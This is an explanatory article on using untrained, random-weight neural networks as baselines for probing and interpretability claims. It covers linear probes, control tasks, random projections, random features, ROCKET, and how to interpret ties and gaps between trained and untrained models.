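# Untrained and Random-Weight Networks as Controls for Claims About Learned Representations

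## What an untrained network controls for

A random-weight baseline is a control for claims about what a neural network has learned. A researcher takes the network's architecture (the layout of its layers and connections), fills in the weights with random numbers, and runs the same analysis on this untrained copy as on the trained network. If the untrained copy scores nearly as well, the trained network's score is weak evidence that the network learned anything from training. Researchers use this control on models of text, images, brain recordings, molecules and much else. Untrained networks often do far better than guessing, because even random layers pass on much of their input in usable form.

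### Encoders, representations and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, using numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little so that the outputs come closer to some target. For example, researchers can train a network on a large collection of text by hiding some of the words and scoring its guesses at them. This is pretraining, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) defines as optimizing a network before anyone adapts it to a particular task. The hidden words are the right answers, so nobody has to label the text.

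The group now wants to sort restaurant reviews into positive and negative. It discards the layer that guessed words and keeps the part that turns a review into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. That part is the encoder. The vector it produces for one review is the representation of that review. (Many encoders produce one vector per word; averaging them gives one for the whole text.)

The group can now add a small classifier and train it on labelled reviews while continuing to train the encoder, which is fine-tuning, or it can freeze the encoder's weights and train only the classifier. Both are forms of transfer, the reuse on one task of what a network learned on another. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a course text, tells students to label which of the two they ran, because results from frozen vectors do not establish how a fine-tuned model behaves. Random-weight baselines belong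 with frozen encoders, since fine-tuning would train the random copy too.

A classifier used only to find out what the vectors contain, rather than to sort reviews, is called a probe. Probes are usually linear, meaning that they compare a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector with a threshold. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced such probes for image networks and likened them to thermometers placed at many points in a model. A property is decodable from a representation if a probe of a stated kind can predict it for examples not used to fit the probe. The kind needs stating because a more flexible probe may easily predict a property that a linear probe cannot.

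This section uses "representation" in a weak sense. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that machine-learning researchers apply the word to any internal activation, whereas philosophers of cognitive science require more. On Harding's criteria, activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to do its task, and the activations can in principle misrepresent the property. An ordinary probe score is evidence only about the first criterion. A network's activations may carry information about a review's sentiment that the network never uses, and comparing the network with an untrained copy would not reveal this.

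### Four sources of a high score

A representation claim states that training gave a network's activations some content, structure or use. In the probing literature, the usual argument is that an encoder learned property Y because a probe predicts Y from its vectors with high accuracy. The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* replaces this with a testable hypothesis that a specific family of functions, trained in a specific manner on a specific dataset, can use features of the representation to predict Y on held-out examples better than it can with a baseline representation. Without the baseline, high accuracy does not show that the encoder learned Y. The post notes that one can train a classifier to recognize objects in a camera's pictures, but nobody says that the camera learned to recognize them.

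Belinkov (2021), in the survey *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether a probe score of 87.8 is high or low. This can't be judged from the score alone. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting benchmark questions in training data, treats it as consensus that probe accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control.

Four things can push the score up.

**The input.** Reviews that contain "delicious" tend to be positive, and a probe can pick that up from word counts without a network. Alain and Bengio cite the data processing inequality, which states that if *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then *I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*). Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If *X* is the sentiment, *Y* the review and *Z* the network's vector, then the vector cannot hold more information about the sentiment than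 the review does. However, the network's layers can make that information easier to read out.

A network's architecture can make classes easier for a probe to distinguish before any training. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small network for recognizing handwritten digits while its weights were still random, and the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers.

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the vectors. To measure how well a probe can do this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, which no representation could have encoded in advance. They then trained probes to predict these labels from the vectors of ELMo, a pretrained language model. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech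 and 92.8% on the arbitrary labels, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The hidden layer added only 0.1 points on parts of speech but 21.6 points on the arbitrary labels, so it mainly increased the probe's capacity to memorize.

**Training.** This is the only one of the four that the claim is about.

Other fields have similar lists. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026), which covers pretrained models of brain recordings, lists a weak comparison method, the architecture alone, the capacity of the probe, and an adaptation step that helps about as much with scrambled labels as with correct ones. Zare assigns a separate control to each.

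A random-weight baseline holds the input, architecture and probe fixed and varies the encoder's weights. For example, *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim, 2026) uses the same preprocessing, method for extracting and pooling vectors, four downstream classifiers and classifier tuning procedure for its pretrained and random encoders.

The trained and untrained encoders are compared using the same type of probe, fitted by the same procedure. But each encoder needs its own fitted probe, and two probes may reach similar scores in different ways. Hewitt and Liang found that probes memorize arbitrary labels more easily from the output of an untrained layer than from trained ones, apparently because word identity is easier to recover there. The untrained baseline therefore does not replace a check on the probe, and they offer their random-label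 tasks as a complement to the baseline.

### A worked example

Take the restaurant reviews again, half of them positive, with invented numbers. The group fits the same kind of linear probe three times.

| What the probe reads | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 50% | |
| Word counts of the review | 77% | 27 points |
| Vectors from the untrained encoder | 79% | 2 points |
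| Vectors from the trained encoder | 84% | 5 points |

Of the 34 points between the chance level of 50% and the reported 84%, 27 come from the input, 2 from the architecture and 5 from training. A reader who sees only the 84% and the chance level may credit training with all 34. The probe has no row of its own because it affects all three contributions. For example, the 27 points are what this probe, fitted on this many labelled reviews, can get from word counts.

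The last difference is the training gain. It is the trained network's score minus the mean score of its random-weight baselines:

training gain = *S*(trained) − [*S*(random₁) + … + *S*(randomₖ)] / *k*

Here *S* is the score and *k* is the number of random draws, each determined by its own seed (the number that starts the random-number generator). If five draws score 78, 79, 79, 79 and 80, their mean is 79 and the gain is 5 points.

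The table's split between input and architecture depends on how the input is represented. If the group had given the probe single letters instead of word counts, the second row would have been lower and the architecture would have seemed to contribute more. The 5-point difference between the trained and untrained networks would not have changed, which is a good reason to compare a trained network with its untrained counterpart and not only with raw input.

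The claim that "most of the score comes from the input" also depends on the scale used to measure the score. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) observe that one extra point of accuracy means something different at 50% than at 99%, so they use the log odds of a correct answer instead. In the example, training raises the odds from 3.8 to 1 to 5.25 to 1. That gain is about 20% of the total rise above chance in log odds, compared with 15% in percentage points.

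In a real case from chemistry with much the same layout, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025, *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*) probed a network that designs molecules step by step from known reactions. They predicted a standard index of drug-likeness and measured *R*², the share of its variation that the prediction accounts for. Ordinary chemical descriptors, with no network, gave about 0.61. The untrained network gave 0.581 and the trained one 0.586. The step from input to architecture is therefore negative, which can happen when an encoder discards or obscures information that the descriptors contain explicitly. The training gain of 0.005 comes from a single random draw of the network, though the authors think more draws would be unlikely to make so small a gain significant.

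### Controls that are easy to confuse with it

Several other comparisons go by the name of "baseline" or "random control", and each answers a question of its own.

- The chance level is what guessing would score, and beating it shows only that the input, the encoder and the probe together yield some signal.
- A raw-input baseline fits the probe to the data without any encoder, so it removes the architecture's contribution along with that of training.
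- Shuffled labels keep the trained encoder and randomize the answers, which shows how well the probe can score when there is nothing real to find.
- Scrambled inputs keep the trained encoder and destroy some order in the data, such as the order of words, to test whether the score depends on that order.
- A from-scratch baseline starts from random weights and then trains the whole network on the downstream task, which tests whether pretraining was needed.

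Shuffled labels probably give the most false reassurance, because a pipeline can pass that test perfectly and still show nothing about training. In the drug-design study, probes fitted to shuffled classification labels fell to chance, so the original scores were real, but the untrained network matched those scores. *Reason to Play* (2026), which compares language models with brain scans of people playing video games, adds randomly initialized copies of its models because earlier work had found that untrained networks can predict such scans nearly as well as trained ones. That finding cast doubt on whether beating shuffled data meant much.

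The from-scratch baseline is the most likely to share a label with the random-weight baseline, since "random initialization" describes both. A from-scratch baseline trains every encoder weight from a random starting point, whereas a random-weight baseline leaves the encoder weights unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues used a from-scratch baseline on photographs of cars. A network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reached 93.3% after fine-tuning, and the same architecture trained from scratch reached 92.7%. With about 8,000 labelled pictures to train on, the task barely needed pretraining. This does not show that the pretrained features were no better than random ones, because the from-scratch network had also learned features, and a frozen random encoder might have done far worse. Zare makes the same distinction in reviewing an earlier EEG benchmark, which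 compared pretrained models with counterparts trained from scratch but did not test a frozen random encoder.

Careful studies run several controls. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) examines which dimensions recur across 162 trained vision models, and repeats the analysis with pure noise, with the main components of the pixels, and with untrained versions of all 79 distinct architectures. All three are null models, which are built to lack the claimed property so that their scores show what the method returns without it. Noise shows how much recurrence arises by chance, the pixel components show how much comes from the images, and the untrained networks show how much comes from the images and architectures together.

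### Three kinds of claim

Researchers use untrained networks to test different claims about what training achieved. The most common claim is that a property, such as the sentiment of a review, the part of speech of a word or the drug-likeness of a molecule, can be decoded from the network's representations. For this claim, the score is a probe's accuracy, and the training gain applies directly.

A claim about transfer is that pretrained features are useful for a new task, whether or not anyone can name what they contain. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim's comparison is of this type. The score is accuracy on the new task, and a small gain from pretraining is evidence about both what the network learned and whether the pretraining was worth doing.

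The remaining kind of claim is that an explanation describes something the network learned. An interpretability method might highlight the pixels behind a decision, or identify a part of the network that responds to one recognizable topic. The control is to run the method on random weights and check whether its explanations still look convincing. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a search for readable features in single dimensions of language models, repeated on randomly initialized copies. Of the 175 features sought, none passed the threshold in untrained copies of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in an untrained Mistral 7B.

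## Why untrained networks produce useful features

An untrained encoder can help a probe only by rearranging information already in the input. Random layers tend to preserve most of that information, and their nonlinearities often put it into a form that a linear probe can use. Much of the mathematics behind this predates modern deep learning, and some researchers have used it to build practical classifiers.

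### Information that is present and information that is accessible

The data processing inequality, by which an encoder's vector *Z* cannot hold more information about the sentiment *X* than the review *Y* does, applies to trained and untrained encoders alike. The reason is that there are two ways to add up what the review and the vector together tell us about the sentiment:

*I*(*X*; *Y*, *Z*) = *I*(*X*; *Y*) + *I*(*X*; *Z* | *Y*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*)

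The vertical bar means "given". Someone who has the review and the weights can compute the vector, so the vector adds nothing once the review is known, and *I*(*X*; *Z* | *Y*) = 0. It follows that

*I*(*X*; *Z*) = *I*(*X*; *Y*) − *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*)

An encoder can lose information about its input but cannot add any, whether its weights are trained or random. Pretraining can still help, for example by giving "delicious" and "superb" similar vectors, so that a probe needs fewer labelled reviews.

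Mutual information does not measure how hard information is to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside a page of hexadecimal code for a picture of the same lion. The code contains more information, but only the photograph would help a person escape in time. A linear probe is similarly limited in what it can extract, so its score measures accessible information. A layer can therefore raise the score while losing some information.

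### Random projections nearly preserve distances

The simplest random layer multiplies the input vector by a matrix of random numbers. If the layer has at least as many outputs as inputs, it almost surely loses nothing, since one could solve for the input. With fewer outputs it must lose something, and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 limits the damage. Freksen (2021), in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*, states it for squared distances. For any *n* points and any ε between 0 and 1, there is a map *f* into *m* dimensions, with *m* proportional to (ln *n*)/ε², such that every pair of points *x* and *y* satisfies

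(1 − ε)‖*x* − *y*‖² ≤ ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖*x* − *y*‖²

The proof uses a map drawn at random, independently of the data. Johnson and Lindenstrauss took the first *m* rows of a random orthogonal matrix, rescaled them, and showed that this map very probably keeps the length of any one vector nearly unchanged. If the chance of failure for one vector is at most 1/*n*², the chance that the map fails for at least one of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 differences between points is below one half. So a map that nearly preserves all the distances exists, and a few redraws should find one.

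To get an actual number of dimensions one needs the constant. Rojo and Nguyen (2010), in *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, start from the known bound *m* ≥ 24 ln *n* / (3ε² − 2ε³). Take 10,000 reviews, each described by its word counts over an English vocabulary of about 171,000 words, and allow an error of ε = 0.2:

*m* ≥ (24 × 9.21) / (0.12 − 0.016) ≈ 2,126

So 2,126 random mixtures of the word counts are enough to keep every squared distance between two reviews within 20% of its original value, and every distance within about 11%. A million reviews would need 3,189 mixtures. The formula does not depend on vocabulary size. Rojo and Nguyen's own bound requires at least 13% fewer mixtures.

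Many text encoders produce vectors of 768 numbers. At that size, the older bound guarantees only that none of some 50 million squared distances changes by more than about 35%, but with normally distributed random weights, the squared distance for a typical pair changes by about 5%.

Freksen also shows that such a map nearly preserves dot products: ⟨*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)⟩ differs from ⟨*x*, *y*⟩ by at most ε‖*x*‖‖*y*‖. A linear probe computes the dot product of its weights *w* with the input. Suppose that a probe on the raw word counts classifies each review by whether ⟨*w*, *x*⟩ is above or below zero, and that this value is always more than ε‖*w*‖‖*x*‖ from zero. If the bound also holds for *w*, a probe with weights *f*(*w*) classifies the projected reviews the same way. Reviews nearer the boundary may change class. Random projection therefore shortens the input while largely preserving what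 a linear probe can do with it, but does not make a hard problem easier.

### A random unit can make a problem linear

A nonlinear layer can make a hard problem easier. The standard example is XOR ("exclusive or"), in which two inputs *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1 and the class is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No linear probe on *a* and *b* gets all four cases right. For any weighted sum of *a* and *b*, the scores of (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as the scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both scores in one pair cannot be above a threshold while both scores in the other pair are below it.

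Suppose we add one unit with random weights and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the random draw gives *h* = max(0, 0.8*a* + 0.9*b* − 0.7). A probe that reads *a*, *b* and *h* can use the score *a* + *b* − 1.9*h*.

| *a* | *b* | Class | *h* | *a* + *b* − 1.9*h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

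A threshold of 0.4 separates the classes. The random unit added no information, since *h* is a function of *a* and *b*, which together already determined the class. But a linear probe on the raw inputs could get at most three of the four cases right.

The unit helps the probe because its output bends somewhere among the four points. With a bias of +0.7 instead of −0.7, it would be positive at all four, so its output would be just another weighted sum and the probe would gain nothing. In Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network, the largest fall in probe error came at the first ReLU, which fits this account.

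With *h* added, the four points no longer lie in one plane, so a linear probe can separate them under any of the 16 possible labellings, not just XOR. Similarly, a linear probe on 768 numbers can fit every two-class labelling of 769 examples, unless the examples all lie in one hyperplane. Perfect accuracy on the examples used to fit a probe therefore means little, so researchers score probes on held-out examples.

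### Many random units approximate a kernel

One random unit may or may not help, but the combined effect of thousands is predictable. This effect is easiest to describe with a kernel, a function *k*(*x*, *y*) that scores how similar two inputs are. Kernel classifiers label a new example by its similarity to the training examples. They can separate classes with curved boundaries, but comparing all pairs of examples is slow on large datasets.

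In 2007 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed a shortcut called random Fourier features. Each feature is a cosine with a random frequency and a random shift:

*z*(*x*) = √2 cos(*w*·*x* + *b*)

Here *b* is uniform between 0 and 2π, and *w* comes from a distribution that depends on the kernel. By the usual rule for products of cosines,

*z*(*x*)*z*(*y*) = cos(*w*·(*x* − *y*)) + cos(*w*·(*x* + *y*) + 2*b*)

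The last term averages to zero over the random shift *b*, which leaves

E[*z*(*x*)*z*(*y*)] = E[cos(*w*·(*x* − *y*))] = *k*(*x*, *y*)

The final equality is Bochner's theorem, under which any suitable kernel that depends only on *x* − *y* is an average of cosines. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2), the entries of *w* are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Two inputs at distance 1 have a kernel value of 0.61. An average over 100 random features is typically off by about 0.08, and an average over 10,000 by about 0.008. A linear classifier on enough random features therefore behaves much like a kernel classifier, without having to compare pairs of inputs.

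Rahimi and Recht's features are a one-layer neural network with random weights and a cosine as its activation function. A random ReLU layer has a kernel too. With standard normal weights and no biases, the expected product of a unit's outputs for *x* and *y* is

‖*x*‖‖*y*‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π

where θ is the angle between the two inputs. So a wide untrained layer comes with a fixed measure of similarity, set by its activation function and the distribution of its weights. If examples that are similar on this measure tend to share a label, a probe will do well. Training can change the measure to suit a task.

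### Convolution and pooling

The layers described so far treat an image as an unordered list of pixels. A convolutional layer instead applies the same small filter at every position, and a pooling layer then combines neighbouring responses. These choices build in the assumptions that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears and that small shifts rarely matter.

In *What is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* (2009), Kevin Jarrett and colleagues measured how well this structure performs without learned filters. The lecture slides *Neural networks* reproduce their results. Jarrett and colleagues used Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of about a hundred kinds of object, with 30 training images per class. Their network had two stages of filters followed by a linear classifier. They varied the steps after the filters and how the filters got their weights.

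| Steps after each set of filters | Random filters, frozen | Filters pretrained without labels, frozen | Pretrained, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 8.8% | 9.1% | 32.0% |
| Absolute value, average pooling | 33.7% | 46.7% | 60.5% |
| Absolute value, contrast normalization, average pooling | 62.9% | 63.7% | 65.5% |

With the filters left random, taking the absolute value of the responses and normalizing their contrast raised accuracy from 8.8% to 62.9%. The absolute value helps because positive and negative responses otherwise cancel when the network averages them. Contrast normalization rescales each response relative to its neighbours. *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (Jarrett, Kvukcuoglu and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up written in 2011, found that this normalization preserves more information about the image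 in the features, even though it removes information about overall signal strength.

The training gain, which is the difference between the two frozen columns, is 13 points with the absolute value alone but 0.8 points once normalization is added. A researcher's estimate of what pretraining contributes therefore depends heavily on which architecture they test.

Jarrett's group also searched for the image that most strongly activates each unit. For random filters, these images were faint stripes at particular angles, much like those for trained filters. In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) proved why this happens in a closely related design, in which a unit squares the filter's responses at all positions and adds them up. If the filter wraps around at the edges, the input of a given total energy that activates the unit most is a pure wave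 at the filter's strongest frequency, with any phase.

A row of four pixels illustrates this. Let the random filter be (0.9, −0.7), and let the last pixel count as a neighbour of the first. The alternating input (½, −½, ½, −½) gives responses of size 0.8 at all four positions. Squaring and summing them gives an output of 4 × 0.64 = 2.56. The constant input (½, ½, ½, ½) has the same energy but gives responses of 0.1 and an output of 0.04. The unit therefore responds 64 times as strongly to alternation as to a flat patch, even though its filter is random. Shifting the alternating input by one pixel leaves the output at 2.56.

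Almost any random filter has one frequency stronger than the rest, and squaring increases the difference. A bank of random filters therefore covers a range of frequencies and orientations, with some tolerance for shifts. Saxe and colleagues proved that a wave is still nearly the best input for filters that do not wrap around, and that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* for an *n*-by-*n* patch.

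They then tested 11 architectures with a linear classifier on grayscale versions of two image collections, NORB (toys photographed from many angles) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Random convolutional networks beat versions with a different random filter at each position by 3.8 points on NORB and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Both kinds beat raw pixels, so convolution explains only part of the advantage over raw pixels.

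On CIFAR-10, the linear classifier scored 28.2% from raw pixels, the best random network 53.2%, and the best trained network 59.5%. Training improved every architecture, but many trained networks scored below random ones with better filter and pooling sizes. Architectures that did well with random weights tended to do well after training, so Saxe and colleagues used random weights to search for good architectures roughly 30 times faster. They suggested that researchers routinely report random-weight performance to separate the architecture's contribution from that of learning.

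### A preference for simple functions

Even networks without convolution are far from arbitrary at random weights. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, drew random weights for small networks with two inputs and one output, computed the output at every point of a 64-by-64 grid, and treated the result as a grayscale image. They then broke the image down into waves and took the average frequency, weighted by the strength of each wave:

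*C*(*f*) = Σ |*f̃*(*k*)| ‖*k*‖ / Σ |*f̃*(*k*)|

Here *f̃*(*k*) is the strength of the wave with frequency *k*. A low value of *C* means that the output changes slowly as the input changes.

Virtually all random ReLU networks had low complexity, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, complexity rose sharply as networks got deeper or weights larger. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalization, which rescales activations to a standard mean and spread, both lowered complexity. The number of units per layer made no difference. The preference for simple functions therefore comes from particular components that engineers have come to favour, and not all neural networks have it. Teney and colleagues built one with no preference among frequencies, which could fit its training data perfectly but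 made nearly random predictions elsewhere.

Researchers saw a similar tendency in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They drew random weights 1,000 times and had each untrained model generate 100 tokens after one random starting token. The sequences were fairly repetitive and compressible, and became more so when ReLU replaced GPT-2's usual activation function.

The supplement to *Neural Redshift* notes that when a target function has low frequency, similar inputs usually have similar labels. Many real tasks are like this, and for them slowly varying random features are a reasonable starting point for a probe. The point about probes is an inference, because Teney and colleagues measured the outputs of random networks and did not fit probes to their hidden layers.

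### ROCKET

In 2019, Angus Dempster, François Petitjean and Geoffrey Webb introduced ROCKET (Random Convolutional Kernel Transform), a classifier for time series such as heartbeat recordings. "Kernel" here means a convolutional filter, not a similarity function.

1. Draw 10,000 random filters, each 7, 9 or 11 numbers long. The weights come from a normal distribution, shifted so that each filter averages zero, and each filter gets a random bias. Each also gets a random dilation, which is the spacing between the time points it reads.
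2. Slide each filter along the series and keep two numbers, the largest response and the share of responses above zero. If the responses are −0.2, 0.5, 0.1, −0.4 and 0.3, these are 0.5 and 0.6.
3. Fit a linear classifier to the resulting 20,000 numbers. This is the only part that uses the labels.

Each choice uses one of the facts above. A filter whose weights average zero ignores the overall level of the series and responds to its shape. The random spacings give the filters a wide range of frequencies, from rapid jitter to slow drift. The two summary numbers discard the position of a pattern, much as pooling does in an image network. The largest response shows whether the pattern occurs, and the share of responses above zero shows how much of the series resembles it. With 20,000 features a linear boundary is easy to find, so for small datasets the method uses ridge regression, which penalizes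 large weights to limit overfitting.

ROCKET's designers chose its filters and summaries to work well without training. A random-weight baseline, as an untrained copy of a pretrained model, has an architecture that suited training and may produce much less useful features from its random weights.

### Where random features fail

All of these mechanisms depend on the label following some similarity that the random network preserves. This fails when XOR is extended to 20 inputs, so that the class is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. There are about a million possible examples, and changing any single input flips the class, so the 20 nearest neighbours of every example all have the opposite label. Features that vary slowly are then misleading, because they take similar values on neighbouring examples. Training does not necessarily help. Teney and colleagues trained ReLU networks on a similar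 task with remainders, and found that on the versions where the label changed most often, the networks fitted the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones.

Another weakness is limited invariance. Pooling makes a network tolerant of small shifts, but nothing in a random convolutional network makes a truck seen from the front resemble a truck seen from the side. The evidence on how much this hurts accuracy is mixed. On NORB, Jarrett's group found that random filters did about as well as trained ones when labelled images were scarce, but that their error stayed high as the number of images grew to 4,860 per class, where the trained network reached 5.6%. Saxe and colleagues, however, got 4.8% error on NORB with random weights. Their network had 48 filters, whereas Jarrett's had only 8 in its first stage and 24 in its second, so the earlier result may be due as much to having too few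 features as to the lack of training.

Depth also makes random features less useful. By the ReLU formula above, two inputs at right angles are about 71° apart after one wide layer and about 33° apart after eight. The representations of all inputs drift towards a common direction, so the differences that a probe needs become a smaller part of each vector. A trained network can counteract this by enlarging the differences that matter for its task, and can build each layer's features from those below.

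In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) froze the first *n* layers of a deeper, eight-layer convolutional network at random weights and trained the remaining layers on ImageNet. Accuracy fell quickly with one and two random layers, and was near chance with three or more. Frozen layers trained on quite different images did much better. When these layers came from a network trained only on man-made objects and the new task was to recognize natural ones, or the reverse, accuracy dropped by 25% at the last transferred layer.

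The near-chance accuracy with three random layers probably understates how much information those layers preserved, because it could also reflect a failure to train the layers above them. Yosinski and colleagues report that this training did not converge and that other settings might have worked much better. Their network also differed from Jarrett's in its activation function and layer sizes.

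## What follows when an untrained network scores as well

Suppose the restaurant-review group had found a tie, with the probe scoring 84% on the trained encoder and 84% on its untrained copies. The argument from such a tie has two premises:

1. If training produced the property that this score measures, the trained network should outscore its untrained copies.
2. The trained network does not outscore them.

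Therefore, the score is no evidence that training produced the property.

The conclusion concerns the evidence. The network may still have learned a great deal, perhaps even about sentiment. Bayes' rule shows why the score loses its force. Let *H* be the hypothesis that training taught the encoder sentiment. Observing a score of at least 84% multiplies the odds of *H* by

P(84% or more | *H*) / P(84% or more | not *H*)

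The numerator is at most 1. Suppose 95 of 100 untrained copies reach 84%, and a trained encoder that had learned nothing about sentiment would reach it just as often. The denominator is then about 0.95, so the odds rise by a factor of at most 1.05, which moves a 50% belief to at most about 51%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports such a tie. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper's experiment used linear probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and from each layer of 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model scored well above chance, but their scores did not differ significantly from those of probes on the random copies at any layer.

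### Ways a tie can mislead

A tie means little if the untrained network already scores about as high as possible. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measures the room for improvement, or headroom, as the difference between a floor, the score from a simple description of the input, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. Chen and colleagues had reported probes that predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Meta's Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg got 92% to 98% from counts of short text fragments in the same conversations, which were role-played to reveal these attributes. With so little headroom, the accuracies cannot establish whether the model represents its users.

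The ceiling may also be far below a perfect score. Garg trained small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) to combine the results of simulated studies, and probed them for the studies' total precision. The probe's *R*² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on noisier data, but the best possible *R*² also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The network recovered 78% of the headroom on the less noisy data and 82% on the noisier data. If an untrained network had also scored 0.40 on the noisier data, training could have added at most 0.07.

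An average score can hide a gain from training. Suppose 90% of the words in a test have only one possible part of speech, and the trained and untrained encoders both get 98% of these right. On the ambiguous words, such as "love", the trained encoder gets 85% and the untrained one 70%. The overall scores are then 96.7% and 95.2%, which a small study could easily report as a tie. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, found a similar pattern when they compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Their probes got more information about parts of speech from BERT's vectors in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, BERT did better in all eleven.

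Rare words raise the same problem. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) suggests that training completely reshapes the vectors of frequent words, while those of rare words keep traces of their random starting values. A test made up mostly of rare words might therefore miss a gain on frequent ones. Researchers can report scores for such groups separately, but they should choose the groups before seeing the scores. Otherwise, they could find a gain somewhere in almost any tie.

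Equal scores may rest on different features. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, imagine a representation that encodes parts of speech only where the word alone does not settle them. It would score below a plain list of word vectors, yet it contains exactly what that list lacks. Their remedy is to fit one probe on the baseline's vectors, fit another on both sets of vectors side by side, and subtract:

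conditional gain = *S*(baseline and trained) − *S*(baseline)

ELMo's second layer carried 0.16 bits of information about parts of speech beyond a word-vector baseline when measured by ordinary subtraction, and 0.20 bits when measured by the conditional method, which gives the probe both representations together. An untrained encoder could also serve as the baseline. If the trained and untrained encoders each score 79% alone but 84% together, the trained one adds something. A careful comparison would also test two untrained encoders together, since extra features can help a probe whatever their source.

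Training can also destroy useful random features and replace them with others. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) reports that a probe did worse on an image network trained with 80% label corruption than on the same network at random weights. A network that lost its random features and then learned equally good ones would tie with its untrained copy, even though training had produced everything the probe used. The tie would show only that training was unnecessary for the score. The Bayesian calculation also fails here, because a trained network that had learned nothing relevant would score below the untrained ones.

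The probe may not detect what training changed. The drug-design network of A S and colleagues learned to propose good molecules, which its untrained copy could not do, but the probes barely distinguished the two. Accuracy is also a coarse measure. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measured how many bits it takes to transmit the labels given the representation, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Probes for arbitrary labels reached up to 96.3% accuracy, but needed 137 to 481 neurons in their second and third layers, compared with 33 to 75 for real linguistic labels. A trained and an untrained encoder could similarly reach the same accuracy while one needed a much larger probe or many more labelled examples.

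Finally, the random network may have structure of its own. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) fed random sequences to untrained transformers and recorded the token each ranked highest. The most preferred token came up 58.5 times as often as it would if all tokens were equally likely. A method that finds structure in a random network may therefore be working correctly, and some researchers defend sparse autoencoders on these grounds. This defence does not support a claim that the network learned the structure, since the structure was there before training.

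### What a gap shows

If a trained network outscores its untrained copies by more than the variation between random draws, the gap shows that training changed something the probe can use. In the search for readable features in *The Signs Were Always There*, the trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and their random copies 0.60 to 0.68, where chance is 0.50. The paper attributes the random copies' above-chance scores to similarities between input vectors that survive random layers. The remaining gap of 0.16 to 0.19 is due to training, but the score alone does not show what training did.

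A probe may succeed on a trained network and fail on an untrained one simply because of word frequency. Suppose training gives rare words shorter vectors, and animal names are rarer than the other words in the test. A probe for animal names could then succeed on the trained network by using vector length, and it would fail on the untrained one. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) checks for this in Pythia-160M, a small language model. One control gives the probe only surface facts about each token, such as its frequency, number of characters and vector length. Another replaces the members of a category with random tokens matched on these facts. If the probe predicts the real category no better than the matched random sets, the result gives no reason to think the model represents the category's meaning.

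The information a probe uses may also be in the input text. Gurnee and Tegmark had reported that Llama-2 represents the coordinates of named places. For places in New York City, Garg predicted the coordinates from the letters of the names alone with an *R*² of 0.33, while the published probes scored 0.22 on the smallest model and 0.36 on the largest. An untrained Llama-2 might score lower than the trained models, but the gap would not show that they had learned a map of the city, because many of the names contain boroughs or street numbers. The evidence was stronger for places worldwide, where the letters gave an *R*² of 0.61 and the probes closed 63% to 77% of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

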